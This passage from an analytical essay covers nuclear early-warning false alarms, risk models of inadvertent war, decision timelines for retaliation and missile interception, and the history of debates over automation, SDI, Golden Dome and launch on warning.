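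False alarms from two sensors might not be independent. A fault in a computer that handles data from both could produce the same false picture twice. Officers who expect an attack may read two ambiguous signals the same way. Both sensors can also correctly detect a launch that is not an attack. Barrett's RAND paper *False Alarms, True Dangers?* lists training exercises among the events that one country might misread. An exercise can raise tension while also putting real missiles on the screen.

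Adding too many sensors could make both false alarms and missed attacks more likely, Ashton Carter argued in a 1987 analysis summarised by Hayes (2018) in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*. Carter, a physicist who later became US defense secretary, thought it very unlikely that several sensors would all be wrong in the same way at once, unless they shared a weakness. He was more worried that people would draw the wrong conclusion from a mixture of true and false readings. Conflicting data, he wrote, were "not an aberration, but the norm". Too many extra sensors could add to these conflicts and complicate the computers behind the sensors. Carter preferred sensors that failed less often and described an attack more precisely.

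The American procedure for crises weakened dual confirmation further. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied the warning system. Blair wrote that NORAD, the US-Canadian command responsible for warning, in effect gave intelligence about Soviet intentions the same weight as satellites or radars, and that any two of the three justified high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence would already point towards war, so an alarm from a single sensor, even a false one, would be enough for high confidence. In the example, such an alarm would be real only 11% of the time. The calculation rightly includes intelligence already, to raise the chance of attack from 0.1% a year to 1% a month, so counting it again as a sensor gives it too much weight. NORAD was also so worried about sabotage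 that it treated the unexplained loss of a sensor during a crisis as a sign of attack.

Nobody knows how often two sensors would falsely agree, because it happens too rarely to measure. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck, treats this as a second layer of uncertainty, because signals are imperfect and the probabilities used to interpret them are also "fuzzy". This second layer can greatly affect how far to trust a confirmed alarm. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the second sensor wrongly confirms one in 1,000 false alarms or one in ten. In a quiet year, an alarm confirmed by both sensors would be real only about 2% of the time, because nearly all the false confirmations come from the one-in-ten case.

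### What a faster computer changes

A faster computer running the same calculation on the same data gives the same answer sooner, which leaves officers more time to telephone a radar site or wait for another sensor. The extra speed does not change how often attacks or false alarms occur, so an alarm that had a 0.1% chance of being real still has that chance.

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) presents the case that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks because it can process huge amounts of data quickly, and the opposing case that automating nuclear systems is highly dangerous. In the quiet-year example, software that removed nine out of ten false alarms would raise the share of alarms that are real from 0.1% to 1%. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, the software would have to cut false alarms to one in 1,000 years, and a few decades of operation could not show that it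 had. If the same software interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, it could also misread both in the same way.

### Alarms that outlast the time to decide

In the 1980s researchers began using NORAD's figures in models of accidental war. Bernard Bereanu treated the warning and launch systems of both countries as one interlocked machine, in which a false alarm in the United States would trigger a launch, which would set off the Soviet warning system and then a Soviet launch. Marsh objected that Bereanu had assumed the automation he was warning about, and wrote that "dependency on computers does not imply control by them." In the American system, trained staff judged the data at every step, and a separate computer system controlled the missiles.

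In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) asked how often a false alarm would still be unresolved when time to decide ran out. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning, and cited evidence that both superpowers expected a serious crisis to force them into this policy. They estimated that, under launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. They did not estimate how likely such a crisis was.

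In this kind of model, false alarms arrive at random, and each takes a random length of time to resolve. If resolving an alarm takes *y* minutes on average and leaders have *w* minutes, the share of alarms still unresolved at the deadline is *e*^(−*w*/*y*). Drawing partly on the 1986 study, Barrett and colleagues took 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of *y*.

The formula's result depends heavily on how much time leaders have. The highest rate of possible threats that NORAD reported between 1977 and 1983 was 255 a year. If each country has alarms at that rate and leaders have 14 minutes, 1.8% of alarms outlast the deadline, and the chance that at least one does so in a 30-day crisis is 54%. The chance falls to 13% with 20 minutes and rises to 91% with 10 minutes. At the lowest rate in those years, 43 alarms a year, the chance with 14 minutes is 12%.

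By the same formula, halving the average time to resolve an alarm would cut the share that outlasts a 10-minute deadline from 5.7% to 0.3%. Faster checking would make no difference if a submarine's missiles left no time to check.

Marsh had already criticised an earlier paper by Sennott and Crissey for counting the wrong events. The figures of 43 to 255 a year refer to calls in which duty officers checked an ambiguous signal, and NORAD did not regard most of these as false alarms. The calls had become more frequent partly because new sensors were more sensitive and the Soviet Union was testing more missiles. Marsh also objected to the assumption that retaliation follows automatically if officers take too long to resolve an alarm.

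Marsh counted only the alarms that had led to a higher-level conference, about one a year. He used "launch on warning" for a launch based on one kind of sensor, before any warhead lands. If a President were willing to do this, the average wait for an accidental war could be as short as a year. "Launch under attack" also comes before any warhead lands, but requires two kinds of sensor to agree. A mistake would then require two false alarms to overlap for at least three minutes, the time needed to carry out the order. Marsh took the worst case to be a second alarm within 27 minutes of the first. If alarms are independent and average one a year, the chance of this is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.005%, which gives an expected wait of 19,467 years.

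That figure depends heavily on which alarms one counts, because the number of overlaps rises with the square of the alarm rate. With 255 alarms a year, the same formula gives more than three overlaps a year.

It also depends on the alarms being independent, which Marsh's account of the actual alarms gives reason to doubt. When NORAD contacted the sensor sites, their displays showed no sign of a launch, so the errors had entered after the data left the sensors. A fault at that stage could produce false signals from two sensors as easily as from one. NORAD exposed these errors by calling the sites, which is a good argument for leaving people enough time to do so.

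### A fault tree of inadvertent war

Engineers estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened by breaking it into steps they can study separately. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, recommended the method for nuclear war but said that adapting it from fields such as nuclear power would need much more research. Barrett and colleagues applied it to inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one country launches because it wrongly believes the other has attacked.

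Barrett and colleagues drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to an accident. On the main path, a false signal passes the officers' checks and reaches a national leader, who then decides to launch. The model multiplies the yearly rate of false signals by the chance of each later step, then adds the results for all the paths. They ran it 10,000 times, drawing each input from a range. They assumed that both countries would require two kinds of sensor in calm periods but accept one in a crisis.

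| Input | Values | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | The Cuban missile crisis, counted as one in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The same crisis |
| Serious false alarms | 0 or 2 a year | NORAD figures for 1977–83, applied to Russia as well |
| Share of alarms that seem to show land-based missiles | 0 to 100% | No data |
| Chance that a leader launches in a calm period | Averages one in three | One case, in 1995, with no launch |
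| Chance that a leader launches in a crisis | 0 to 100% | No cases |

The model's average estimate of the chance of inadvertent war was 2% per year. The median was 0.9%, and 90% of results fell between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders never believed an alarm in calm periods, the average fell to 1%. About half the risk therefore came from crises, although the two countries were in crisis for well under 1% of the time in the model.

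The last two inputs in the table are the probabilities that a leader launches, which would both be 100% for York's "pre-programmed President", who always follows the warning. Since the risk is proportional to these probabilities, replacing the leader with an automatic launch would raise the average from 2% to roughly 5% a year. The increase is modest only because Barrett and colleagues already assumed that leaders would launch in a third to a half of cases. If real leaders would launch in one case out of 100, the yearly risk would be about 0.05%, and automation would multiply it a hundredfold. The model cannot show whether short warning times make leaders launch automatically, because the probability that they launch is one of its guessed inputs.

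The method also understates the benefit of having fewer false alarms. Barrett and colleagues used the number of past alarms that had not reached a leader to estimate the chance that the next one would. After 30 such alarms, their formula gives an average chance of 1 in 32, but after 15 it gives 1 in 17. Halving the number of alarms nearly doubles the estimated chance that each will reach a leader. The estimate rises because there is less evidence, and the increase does not mean that a quieter warning system is riskier.

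The time available to decide had a clearer effect. If both countries kept their missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the median risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. Keeping forces off alert half the time reduced it from 0.9% to 0.5%, and neither measure needs a faster computer.

The lack of an inadvertent nuclear war so far rules out only the highest risk estimates. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without one justified rejecting an average risk above 8% a year. At 2% a year, there would still be a 47% chance of going 37 years without such a war. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, used Bayesian statistics to estimate that the chance of a nuclear war over the previous 66 years had been greater than 50%. A 50% chance spread evenly over that period is about 1% a year. This is close to Barrett and colleagues' median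 estimate, but Lundgren also included wars that grow out of a crisis or a conventional conflict.

Better data exist on whether American forces would carry out an order to launch. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which commands the country's nuclear forces. The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and carry it out in time. It also rates connectivity below 96% as unacceptable for a radio link between airborne command posts and missile silos. The results are classified, and Hayes points out that the calculation of whether a weapon will reach its target assumes that someone properly issued the order. For false alarms, Barrett and colleagues had to use 30-year-old figures because NORAD had stopped releasing such figures in the mid-1980s.

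## Engineering studies: how much time each decision allows

Risk models assume how many minutes a leader has to decide. Engineers have to account for each of those minutes, and their totals are very different for a decision to retaliate and a decision to intercept. The table traces both decisions from the launch of an enemy missile, assuming a flight time of 30 minutes for a land-based missile and 12 minutes for one from a nearby submarine.

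| Minutes and seconds after launch | Retaliation, land-based missile | Retaliation, submarine missile | Interception, land-based missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:45 | Satellites see the engines | Same | Earliest shot, fully automatic |
| 1:15 | Computers process the data | Same | Earliest shot after a 30-second check |
| 2:50 | Duty officers confer | Same | Engines burn out and boost phase ends |
| 8:00 | President has heard the facts | Same | Warheads coast in midcourse |
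| 9:00 | | Last moment to order a launch | |
| 12:00 | | Warhead lands | |
| 15:00 | Radar confirms the attack | | Radar tracks the warheads |
| 27:00 | Last moment to order a launch | | |
| 29:30 | | | Final descent begins |
| 30:00 | Warhead lands | | Last chance has gone |

The warning times come from *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) by the American computer scientist Alan Borning. He wrote that satellites detect a missile's heat within seconds and that the processed data are ready within minutes. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain can detect a land-based missile about halfway through its flight. The table gives the officers three minutes because they took three minutes and 12 seconds to dismiss a false alarm in June 1980. The three minutes for carrying out a launch order come from Marsh, and the three minutes for reaching and briefing the President are an assumption.

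On these figures, the President has 19 minutes to decide about a land-based attack if he acts on satellite data alone, and 12 if he waits for radar. He has one minute to decide about the submarine missile, and radar may not have confirmed the attack by then. Most American silos are far inland, so a missile with so short a flight would probably be heading for Washington or a bomber base near the coast. It would threaten the President more than the silo-based missiles he might order launched. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a President would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

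The deadlines at minutes 9 and 27 exist only under launch on warning. Borning described a proposal by Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, for a policy of "no immediate second use", under which nobody would have authority to strike back for 24 hours after a Soviet attack. Submarines could easily wait that long, but it was doubtful whether the command system could still send the order a day later. The order for a single fixed plan of massive retaliation can be one bit of information, plus codes to prove it is genuine. Leaders who want to choose among targets also need damage reports, and communications that can carry those reports after a nuclear attack.

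Interception, unlike retaliation, cannot wait until after the attack. *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) puts the boost phase at about three minutes, midcourse at 20 to 30 minutes and the final descent at 30 seconds. The length of the boost phase depends on the fuel. In the American Physical Society's (2025) models of North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds and the solid-fuel Hwasong-18 for 170.

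*The "Golden Dome"*, a 2026 talk to the same society, gives an interceptor at most 95 of the 170 seconds to reach its target. Even an automatic system probably could not fire until 45 seconds after a solid-fuel missile's engines ignite, and it would usually need another 30 seconds or more to determine that the rocket is an intercontinental missile on an attacking course. With these timings, the United States would need 4,000 interceptors in orbit to defend against one missile, because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment.

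A rough calculation gives the price of asking a person. Suppose an officer takes 30 seconds more to approve the shot. The interceptor then has 65 seconds to fly. Its reach shrinks in proportion to its flying time, and the area it can cover shrinks with the square of its reach:

interceptors needed = 4,000 × (95 ÷ 65)² ≈ 8,500

Allowing half a minute for human judgement would therefore more than double the size of the system. That would still be too little time to consult the President, who in the table hears the facts five minutes after the engines have burned out, so a boost-phase defence has to fire on authority given in advance.

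People have more time to decide for the other two phases. Midcourse lasts long enough for people to confer and approve an attack on the incoming warheads. The final descent lasts only seconds, but the defenders have tracked the warheads for many minutes by then and can give permission to fire before it begins. The computers then choose targets and time each shot.

### Sentinel and Safeguard

The first American antimissile systems divided the work between people and computers. Sentinel, which the Johnson administration announced in 1967, was meant to protect the country against a small Chinese attack. According to Time's March 1969 article *The ABM*, Sentinel's long-range radar could see about 1,500 miles and would detect an attack 10 to 15 minutes after launch, leaving about 15 minutes before impact. Nobody could fire an interceptor until a person had decided that the attack was real and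 the President had authorised firing.

Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, traced Safeguard's technical design to Nike-X, a 1963 Army project. The long-range Spartan missile was to intercept warheads above the atmosphere. Any that got through would face Sprint, a small missile with very high acceleration. Sprint could wait until the air had slowed the decoys and separated them from the heavier warheads, but by then only seconds remained. Phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, could track far more objects than the rotating dishes of earlier systems.

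The computers had to track every object, predict its path, pick out the likely warheads, assign interceptors and guide them. Bell Laboratories and its partners wrote about two million instructions for Safeguard, the Nixon administration's version of Sentinel. A President could approve the start of such a battle but not the individual shots. He would also have to approve it in the same few minutes he was deciding whether to retaliate. Because the interceptors carried nuclear warheads, a mistaken approval would set off nuclear explosions over or near North America.

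Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, two physicists who had worked on nuclear weapons, published the best-known technical critique in *Scientific American* in March 1968. They argued that even a modest attacker could defeat Sentinel with light decoys, clouds of radar-reflecting wire and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would block radar by ionising the air. The attacker would control both how many objects the computers had to sort and how much the radar could detect, and faster processing would help only with the sorting.

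In the Senate debate of August 1969, Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator from Maine, objected that Safeguard depended on "untested subsystems for logic and computing functions" (Muskie 1969, *Safeguard and National Priorities*). He feared that these would fail against a large and sophisticated attack. The Armed Services Committee had answered such worries by saying it was prudent to resolve any doubt in favour of confidence in the system. Muskie replied that Soviet planners would assume Safeguard worked perfectly and respond to it, whether or not its computers actually did.

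Nobody knew how to settle the question by experiment. Time quoted Jerome Wiesner as saying that experts lacked vital data about both the attacking missiles and the defence, so "we just pick some numbers that seem rational". Richard Stubbing, an official at the Budget Bureau, studied $40 billion worth of aircraft and missile projects begun since 1955, which were simpler systems than Safeguard, and found that less than 40% of the effort had produced electronics that performed acceptably.

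Safeguard survived one Senate vote only because the Vice-President broke a 50–50 tie. By the time Congress closed it, the programme had cost over $30 billion in 2010 prices. Spinardi treats the closure as strong evidence against the belief that large weapons projects become impossible to stop. It also counts against the third step of the claim about automatic control, that machines take over once people are too slow, because the United States built a missile defence that ran at machine speed and then went back to having none.

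### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), focused mainly on destroying missiles in the boost phase. A rising missile is bright, fragile and slow compared with a warhead, and destroying it removes all the warheads and decoys it would have released. But the defence would have to fire in the first three minutes of the flight instead of the last 15.

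A panel under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, studied the technology for the Pentagon in 1983. It estimated that the software to run the battle could need up to 10 million lines of code, and said this would be harder to write and test than any software yet attempted. It also concluded that some automation of the decision to fire was inevitable. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the President that he was out of the decision. George Keyworth, the President's science adviser, replied that he certainly had not told him.

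Supporters of an automatic response could point out that a mistaken shot at a space rocket would be far less serious than a mistaken nuclear strike. Most of the proposed weapons were lasers, particle beams or small homing rockets, although one, the X-ray laser, drew its power from a nuclear explosion. The comparison is fair, but a government that saw its satellites or test missiles destroyed during a crisis might well think an attack had begun.

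An enemy could also shorten the time available by building missiles that burn faster. Contractors working for Fletcher's panel found that a missile could finish burning in about 50 seconds, with some loss of payload. On the timings in the 2026 talk, an automatic system would then have five seconds between its earliest shot and the end of the boost phase, and a system that stopped to check would have no time left. Bethe, Garwin and colleagues judged in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* (1984) that SDI was unlikely ever to protect the whole country and would greatly expand the arms race.

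The sharpest dispute was over software. In 1985 the programme's managers set up a panel on computing for battle management, later known as the Eastport Study Group. One member was David Parnas, a software engineer who had advised the US Navy for years and had no objection to military work. He resigned that June, giving up a consultancy that paid $1,000 a day, and explained why in a series of short essays.

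Parnas argued that programs are less predictable than other engineering products. If a steel beam holds ten tons and twelve tons, an engineer can assume it will hold eleven, but one wrong character can make a program behave quite differently on inputs that are almost the same. Programmers make large programs reliable by using them, watching them fail and correcting them. Parnas did not believe anyone could do this for SDI. The designers could not know what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like, and could not stage a realistic test. The system would be losing sensors, weapons and computers while it fought, and the battle would be over before a programmer could find a mistake. Even if the software happened to be correct, nobody would have good grounds to trust it.

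The rest of the panel disagreed. In its December 1985 report, the panel called the software feasible but criticised the contractors for leaving the programming until after they had designed the weapons. It recommended many small groups of sensors and weapons, each able to fight with little help from the others. The groups would waste some shots on targets that another group had already hit, but each group's program would be simpler, and engineers could learn something about the whole system by testing part of it. Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman, and Charles Seitz, another member, defended this position against Parnas in a public debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

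The panel's design addresses some of Parnas's objections, particularly the one about losing parts of the system during the battle, but not the one about the enemy. If every group's program contains the same wrong assumption about Soviet decoys, all the groups will fail together. Parnas also doubted that the groups could be as independent as the panel supposed, since an efficient defence has to pass information about targets from one group to the next.

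Other supporters said that a defence need not be perfect, because an attacker who is unsure how well it works will hesitate. This is a fair argument for a system that adds to deterrence, but Reagan's aim was to replace deterrence. In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached a view close to Parnas's. It found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real battle, and noted that large programs such as the telephone network's had become dependable only through long use. The government never built the system, so no test has settled the dispute.

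### Reliability without a test in use

Borning applied the same reasoning to the computers behind a nuclear launch. He thought engineers could make hardware very reliable and better methods would remove many programming errors. He was more worried about the specification, the document that sets out what a program should do. In 1960 a new radar reported the rising moon as a Soviet attack because nobody had thought of the moon when writing the specification. A mathematical proof that the program was correct would not have helped, since it would only have shown that the program met its specification. Programmers can now prove much larger programs correct than they could in 1987, but these proofs have the same limit.

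Repairs and backups can introduce new faults. Borning cited an estimate that 20% to 50% of corrections put a new error into a program. The first space shuttle carried four identical computers and a fifth with different software, so that no single failure would matter. A correction to the timing of these computers left a 1 in 67 chance that they would start out of step, and this delayed the first launch.

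Using a system in a nuclear crisis would uncover such faults, but Borning pointed out that the highest level of American warning conference, which brings in the President, had never met. A system would have to work in about 300 crises in a row for its owners to be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in 100. Exercises can supply some of the evidence, but only for situations their designers had thought of.

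Borning used a proposal by Garwin, the physicist who had criticised Sentinel, to show what a calculation can leave out. Garwin wanted the United States to be able to launch about 50 Minuteman missiles under attack if its submarines became vulnerable. The missiles would take off unarmed and be armed in flight by a coded command. Planners would fix the whole decision in advance, and the President or his successor would only judge whether a massive attack was under way. Garwin presented this as a sensible design, though it is very close to York's "pre-programmed President".

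Garwin calculated that random noise would almost never imitate the launch code, and that even 1,000 random signals a minute would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but called it very misleading, because it covered only one way the system could fail. Garwin's plan relied on several infrared satellites without waiting for radar, so it gave up dual confirmation. The Soviet Union would also see 50 missiles approaching and have no way to tell that they were unarmed. Borning expected a government that adopted launch on warning to switch it on only in a crisis. He took this as an admission that the government did not fully trust its sensors, even though it would be relying on them just when caution mattered most.

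Borning did not think the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had brought the United States close to firing its missiles. The procedures gave people enough time to notice that a computer was wrong. His argument is therefore strongest against systems that do not allow that time, such as boost-phase defences and launch on warning against submarine missiles. It applies less to riding out an attack, although nobody can fully test the command system for that either, because it has to work after nuclear explosions.

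### Golden Dome

The United States returned to boost-phase defence after SDI, and physicists kept finding that time was an obstacle. A study group of the American Physical Society named the short time for detection, decision, launch and interception as the chief difficulty. Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003) reported the group's conclusion that none of the concepts it had examined would be viable for the foreseeable future.

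In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile defence, soon named Golden Dome. The order called for "at minimum" a large number of space-based interceptors able to hit missiles in the boost phase (Stein, Lewis and Lair 2026, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*). A month later the American Physical Society published *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues 2025), a study of whether such defences could protect the United States. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, the study found that the existing midcourse system could not be expected, within 15 years, to work reliably against more than the simplest attacks by a few relatively unsophisticated missiles.

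Estimates of how many space interceptors are needed vary widely. The 2026 talk gives 40,000 for a salvo of ten solid-fuel missiles, while Scientific American reported a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) figure of about 7,800 for ten missiles fired nearly at once. The estimates depend heavily on how long the enemy missiles' engines burn, how fast the interceptors fly and how long the defence waits before firing. Stein and colleagues concluded that the defence would be expensive and brittle, and that Russia and China could easily get around it.

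The programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, has set narrower aims than the order. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that in September he gave priority to defending against attacks by states such as North Korea and surprise strikes on American leaders. A first stage, due in 2028, is to link existing systems, and a second, due in 2035, is to add new technology. Guetlein put the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the CBO estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that carried out the whole order.

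Space-based interceptors are still at the prototype stage. In August 2026, 12 companies passed the first of four tests, which covered designs and components, according to Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026). The Space Force has promised an initial capability in 2028, but its plan for the competition scheduled the first actual interceptions for June 2029. Guetlein said the Pentagon would decide on production only after all four tests. In April he had told Congress that it would not build the boost-phase interceptors unless it could afford them in large numbers (The Washington Times, 2026). In mid-November the programme was still moving ahead with money already committed from the 2026 budget, according to his deputy in DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

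No published rule sets out who must authorise an interception. Guetlein did not mention the subject in his written testimony to the Senate, *Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities* (2026). In August he said that operators would be able to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. He expected them to use more as a battle sped up. A month later he said that in peacetime the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop".

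Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, went further, arguing that the system must make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). A contractor told Defense One (2025) that AI could move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they supervise the firing and can stop it. He thought this could cut the crew from a dozen people to two. Patriot and Aegis, shorter-range defences that can already fire automatically, have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft.

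Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome and accept that people could not approve each shot in a large attack. But they object that Guetlein described a slider without saying who moves it. Someone has to judge that the threat has accelerated, and an enemy may learn what leads that person to switch to automatic fire. They found that the contracts awarded so far fund sensors and interceptors but not the rules that connect the two.

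The slider also has a timing problem. An attack that begins with a surprise launch leaves 75 seconds before the earliest checked shot, so operators would have to select automatic fire before the attack, based on intelligence or in response to a crisis. Like Borning's government, they would be switching on an untested system when mistakes are most dangerous. An error could destroy a missile on a test flight or a rocket launching a satellite, but it would not cause a nuclear explosion, because interceptors of this kind destroy their targets by collision.

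Guetlein told the Senate that Golden Dome would "expand decision space". If this automatic defence could stop a few submarine missiles aimed at Washington, the President would have more than a minute to decide whether to retaliate. This benefit depends on how far the President trusts the defence, because a President who doubts it will still feel compelled to give the order before the warhead lands.

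### Hypersonic and manoeuvring weapons

Porter based her case partly on hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre and fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The warheads of older intercontinental missiles already exceed that speed, re-entering the atmosphere at about 20 times the speed of sound. A rocket carries a hypersonic glider into the upper atmosphere, where the glider loses speed to air resistance. At an average of 5 kilometres per second, it would take 33 minutes to cover 10,000 kilometres. David Wright and Cameron Tracy modelled such flights in 2021 and found that gliders would cross intercontinental distances more slowly than comparable ballistic missiles on low trajectories.

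Satellites can detect the rocket that launches the glider, so the first warning does not come later either. Radar does detect a glider later, because it stays low. An object at a height of 1,000 kilometres rises above a radar's horizon when it is about 3,400 kilometres away, while one at 40 kilometres does so at about 700 kilometres. If both travel at 6 kilometres per second, a radar near the target detects the high object about nine minutes before it arrives and the glider about two minutes before.

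This matters most to a government that wants to launch on warning but insists on dual confirmation. In the table, radar confirms a ballistic attack at minute 15, and the last moment for an order is minute 27. If the glider also passes below the horizon of the distant radars, confirmation comes after that moment, and the government must act on satellite warning alone or ride out the attack. New satellites can follow a glider by its heat, but they use the same kind of sensor as the satellites that gave the first warning, so they are a weaker check on that warning than radar is. Computers can also predict a ballistic warhead's target soon after the missile's engines stop, but a glider's target stays uncertain for longer because it can turn towards a different city or missile field much later.

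Over shorter distances, the effect depends on which older weapon is used for comparison. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes 67 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometres, while one flying at eight times the speed of sound takes about seven. A ballistic missile takes roughly as long as the faster cruise missile. The Soviet Union already faced similarly short flight times in the 1980s, when Borning put the flight of the American Pershing II from western Europe at 12 minutes or less.

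In his Senate testimony, Guetlein described threats that are "faster, more maneuverable, and more numerous". But his list included Russia's Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that took about 15 hours to fly 14,000 kilometres in an October 2025 test, according to the Russian military. It also included North Korea's new solid-fuel missiles, which crews do not have to fuel before firing. These reach the United States no sooner than liquid-fuel missiles do, but they cut the time a boost-phase interceptor has to reach its target from 214 seconds to 95.

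## Declassified records: the American debate on launching on warning

In the late 1950s, before they had a radar that could warn of a missile attack, American officials began to argue about how to respond to such a warning. In the late 1940s Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and later the land-based missiles, expected to need 45 days to go to war. By the beginning of the 1960s it had 15 minutes, according to Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues' *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (1975), a formerly secret history written for the Pentagon.

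Many of the papers from this debate are public because the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington, collected them from archives and through declassification requests. In May 1958 Robert Fearey, a State Department official, considered when a President could consult the British prime minister before a nuclear strike. If sensors had detected an attack but nothing had landed, he thought "there might be time" to discuss whether the warning was accurate. A year later Jerome Wiesner told President Eisenhower that sensors able to detect Soviet missiles at launch would give the United States time to fire its own missiles before they were destroyed.

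The National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on Continental Defense* (1960), a top-secret discussion paper, was more doubtful. SAC could send up its bombers on uncertain warning because the crews would turn back unless they received a further order, but nobody could recall a missile. According to the paper, a new chain of radars, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, would give about 15 minutes' notice of a large attack, and satellites perhaps 25. The paper questioned whether either would be enough time to inform the right officials, convince them that the attack was real and send out the order. It also doubted that any warning system could be trustworthy enough to justify launching missiles before a bomb had exploded.

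They therefore wanted missiles that could survive an attack, based in silos, on trains and in submarines, and a bomb alarm system to report actual nuclear explosions. They estimated that the Soviet Union would need 33 of its best 1960 missiles to be 90% sure of subjecting a target to more than 100 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. They expected that number to fall to eight by mid-1963 and perhaps four in the second half of the decade. Silos would protect the missiles for some years, but each improvement in Soviet accuracy would strengthen the case for launching early.

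The planners also considered a rule, written in advance, that would let commanders launch the surviving missiles if more than a given number of bases reported hits. Commanders would not have to wait for Washington, which might no longer exist. The planners were considering this form of predelegation ten years before York described a "pre-programmed President". But the rule required nuclear explosions, not just a warning, and officers would have carried it out. The planners did not want to rely on such a rule alone, because nobody could foresee all the ways a nuclear war might begin. For example, if the Soviet Union had held back some of its missiles, the United States might want to do the same.

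### Faster missiles and better sensors

Robert McNamara was more confident in November 1961, when Senator John Stennis asked him whether 15 minutes was long enough to pass on a warning, give the order and launch before enemy weapons landed. McNamara told Congress that it would allow an emergency conference with the President and the launch of every bomber on alert, all the Atlas E missiles and a third of the older Atlas Ds. William Burr, who edited the archive's first collection of these papers in 2001, was sceptical because crews could launch an Atlas quickly only if it was already fuelled and on alert.

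McNamara apparently did not want to use this ability. According to a witness, General Bernard Schriever once argued for infrared satellites because they would make launch on warning possible. McNamara was furious and said the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if avoiding it took 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The story depends on one man's later recollection, but McNamara did refuse to deploy the satellites in August 1962, partly because silos had made early warning less important.

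Missiles were nevertheless becoming quicker to launch. The radars, together with the quick-firing Titan II and Minuteman, allowed the United States to put land-based missiles on alert from 1962, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016). During the Cuban missile crisis that October, the Air Force secretary, Eugene Zuckert, told Kennedy that 20 Minuteman missiles on normal alert could launch within 30 seconds. He also assured Kennedy that special safety measures meant the first missiles would take hours to fire, but in fact their crews could have launched them at once.

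Speed was useful for attack as well as for escape. In 1964 the Air Force listed 600 "time-urgent" targets, mainly Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, which it wanted to destroy before the weapons there could take off. It allowed 1.67 missiles per target to make up for failures, or about 1,000 in all, the number McNamara had approved. Part of the demand for a fast force therefore came from these targets, and would have existed even if American silos had been indestructible.

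By 1968 SAC's planners were worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the missile fields to keep Minuteman missiles from launching. They called firing on warning "the best military answer" but "politically unacceptable". They hoped the objections would fade as new sensors arrived and the procedures for consulting national leaders became more "streamlined". They noted that a faster launch would require changes to safety rules and crew checklists. The planners meant to gain speed by shortening human procedures and did not propose replacing the people who carried them out.

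The Nixon White House publicly opposed launch on warning. Some opponents of missile defence, including Senator Albert Gore Sr., had apparently suggested it as another way to save the Minuteman missiles. In May 1969 Lawrence Lynn, a defence analyst on Henry Kissinger's staff, drafted a reply for newspaper columnists that called the idea "dangerous and irresponsible". Lynn said that half the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false. He added that a new infrared satellite might produce only one false alarm a year, which made launch on warning look more workable. York, who was fighting the White House over Safeguard, condemned the idea just as firmly the next spring.

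The infrared satellites began operating in 1971 and doubled the warning time for a land-based attack to nearly 30 minutes. But a Pentagon review panel had warned in 1970 that perhaps no President could be sure an attack was in progress until nuclear weapons had exploded.

### The option enters the war plan

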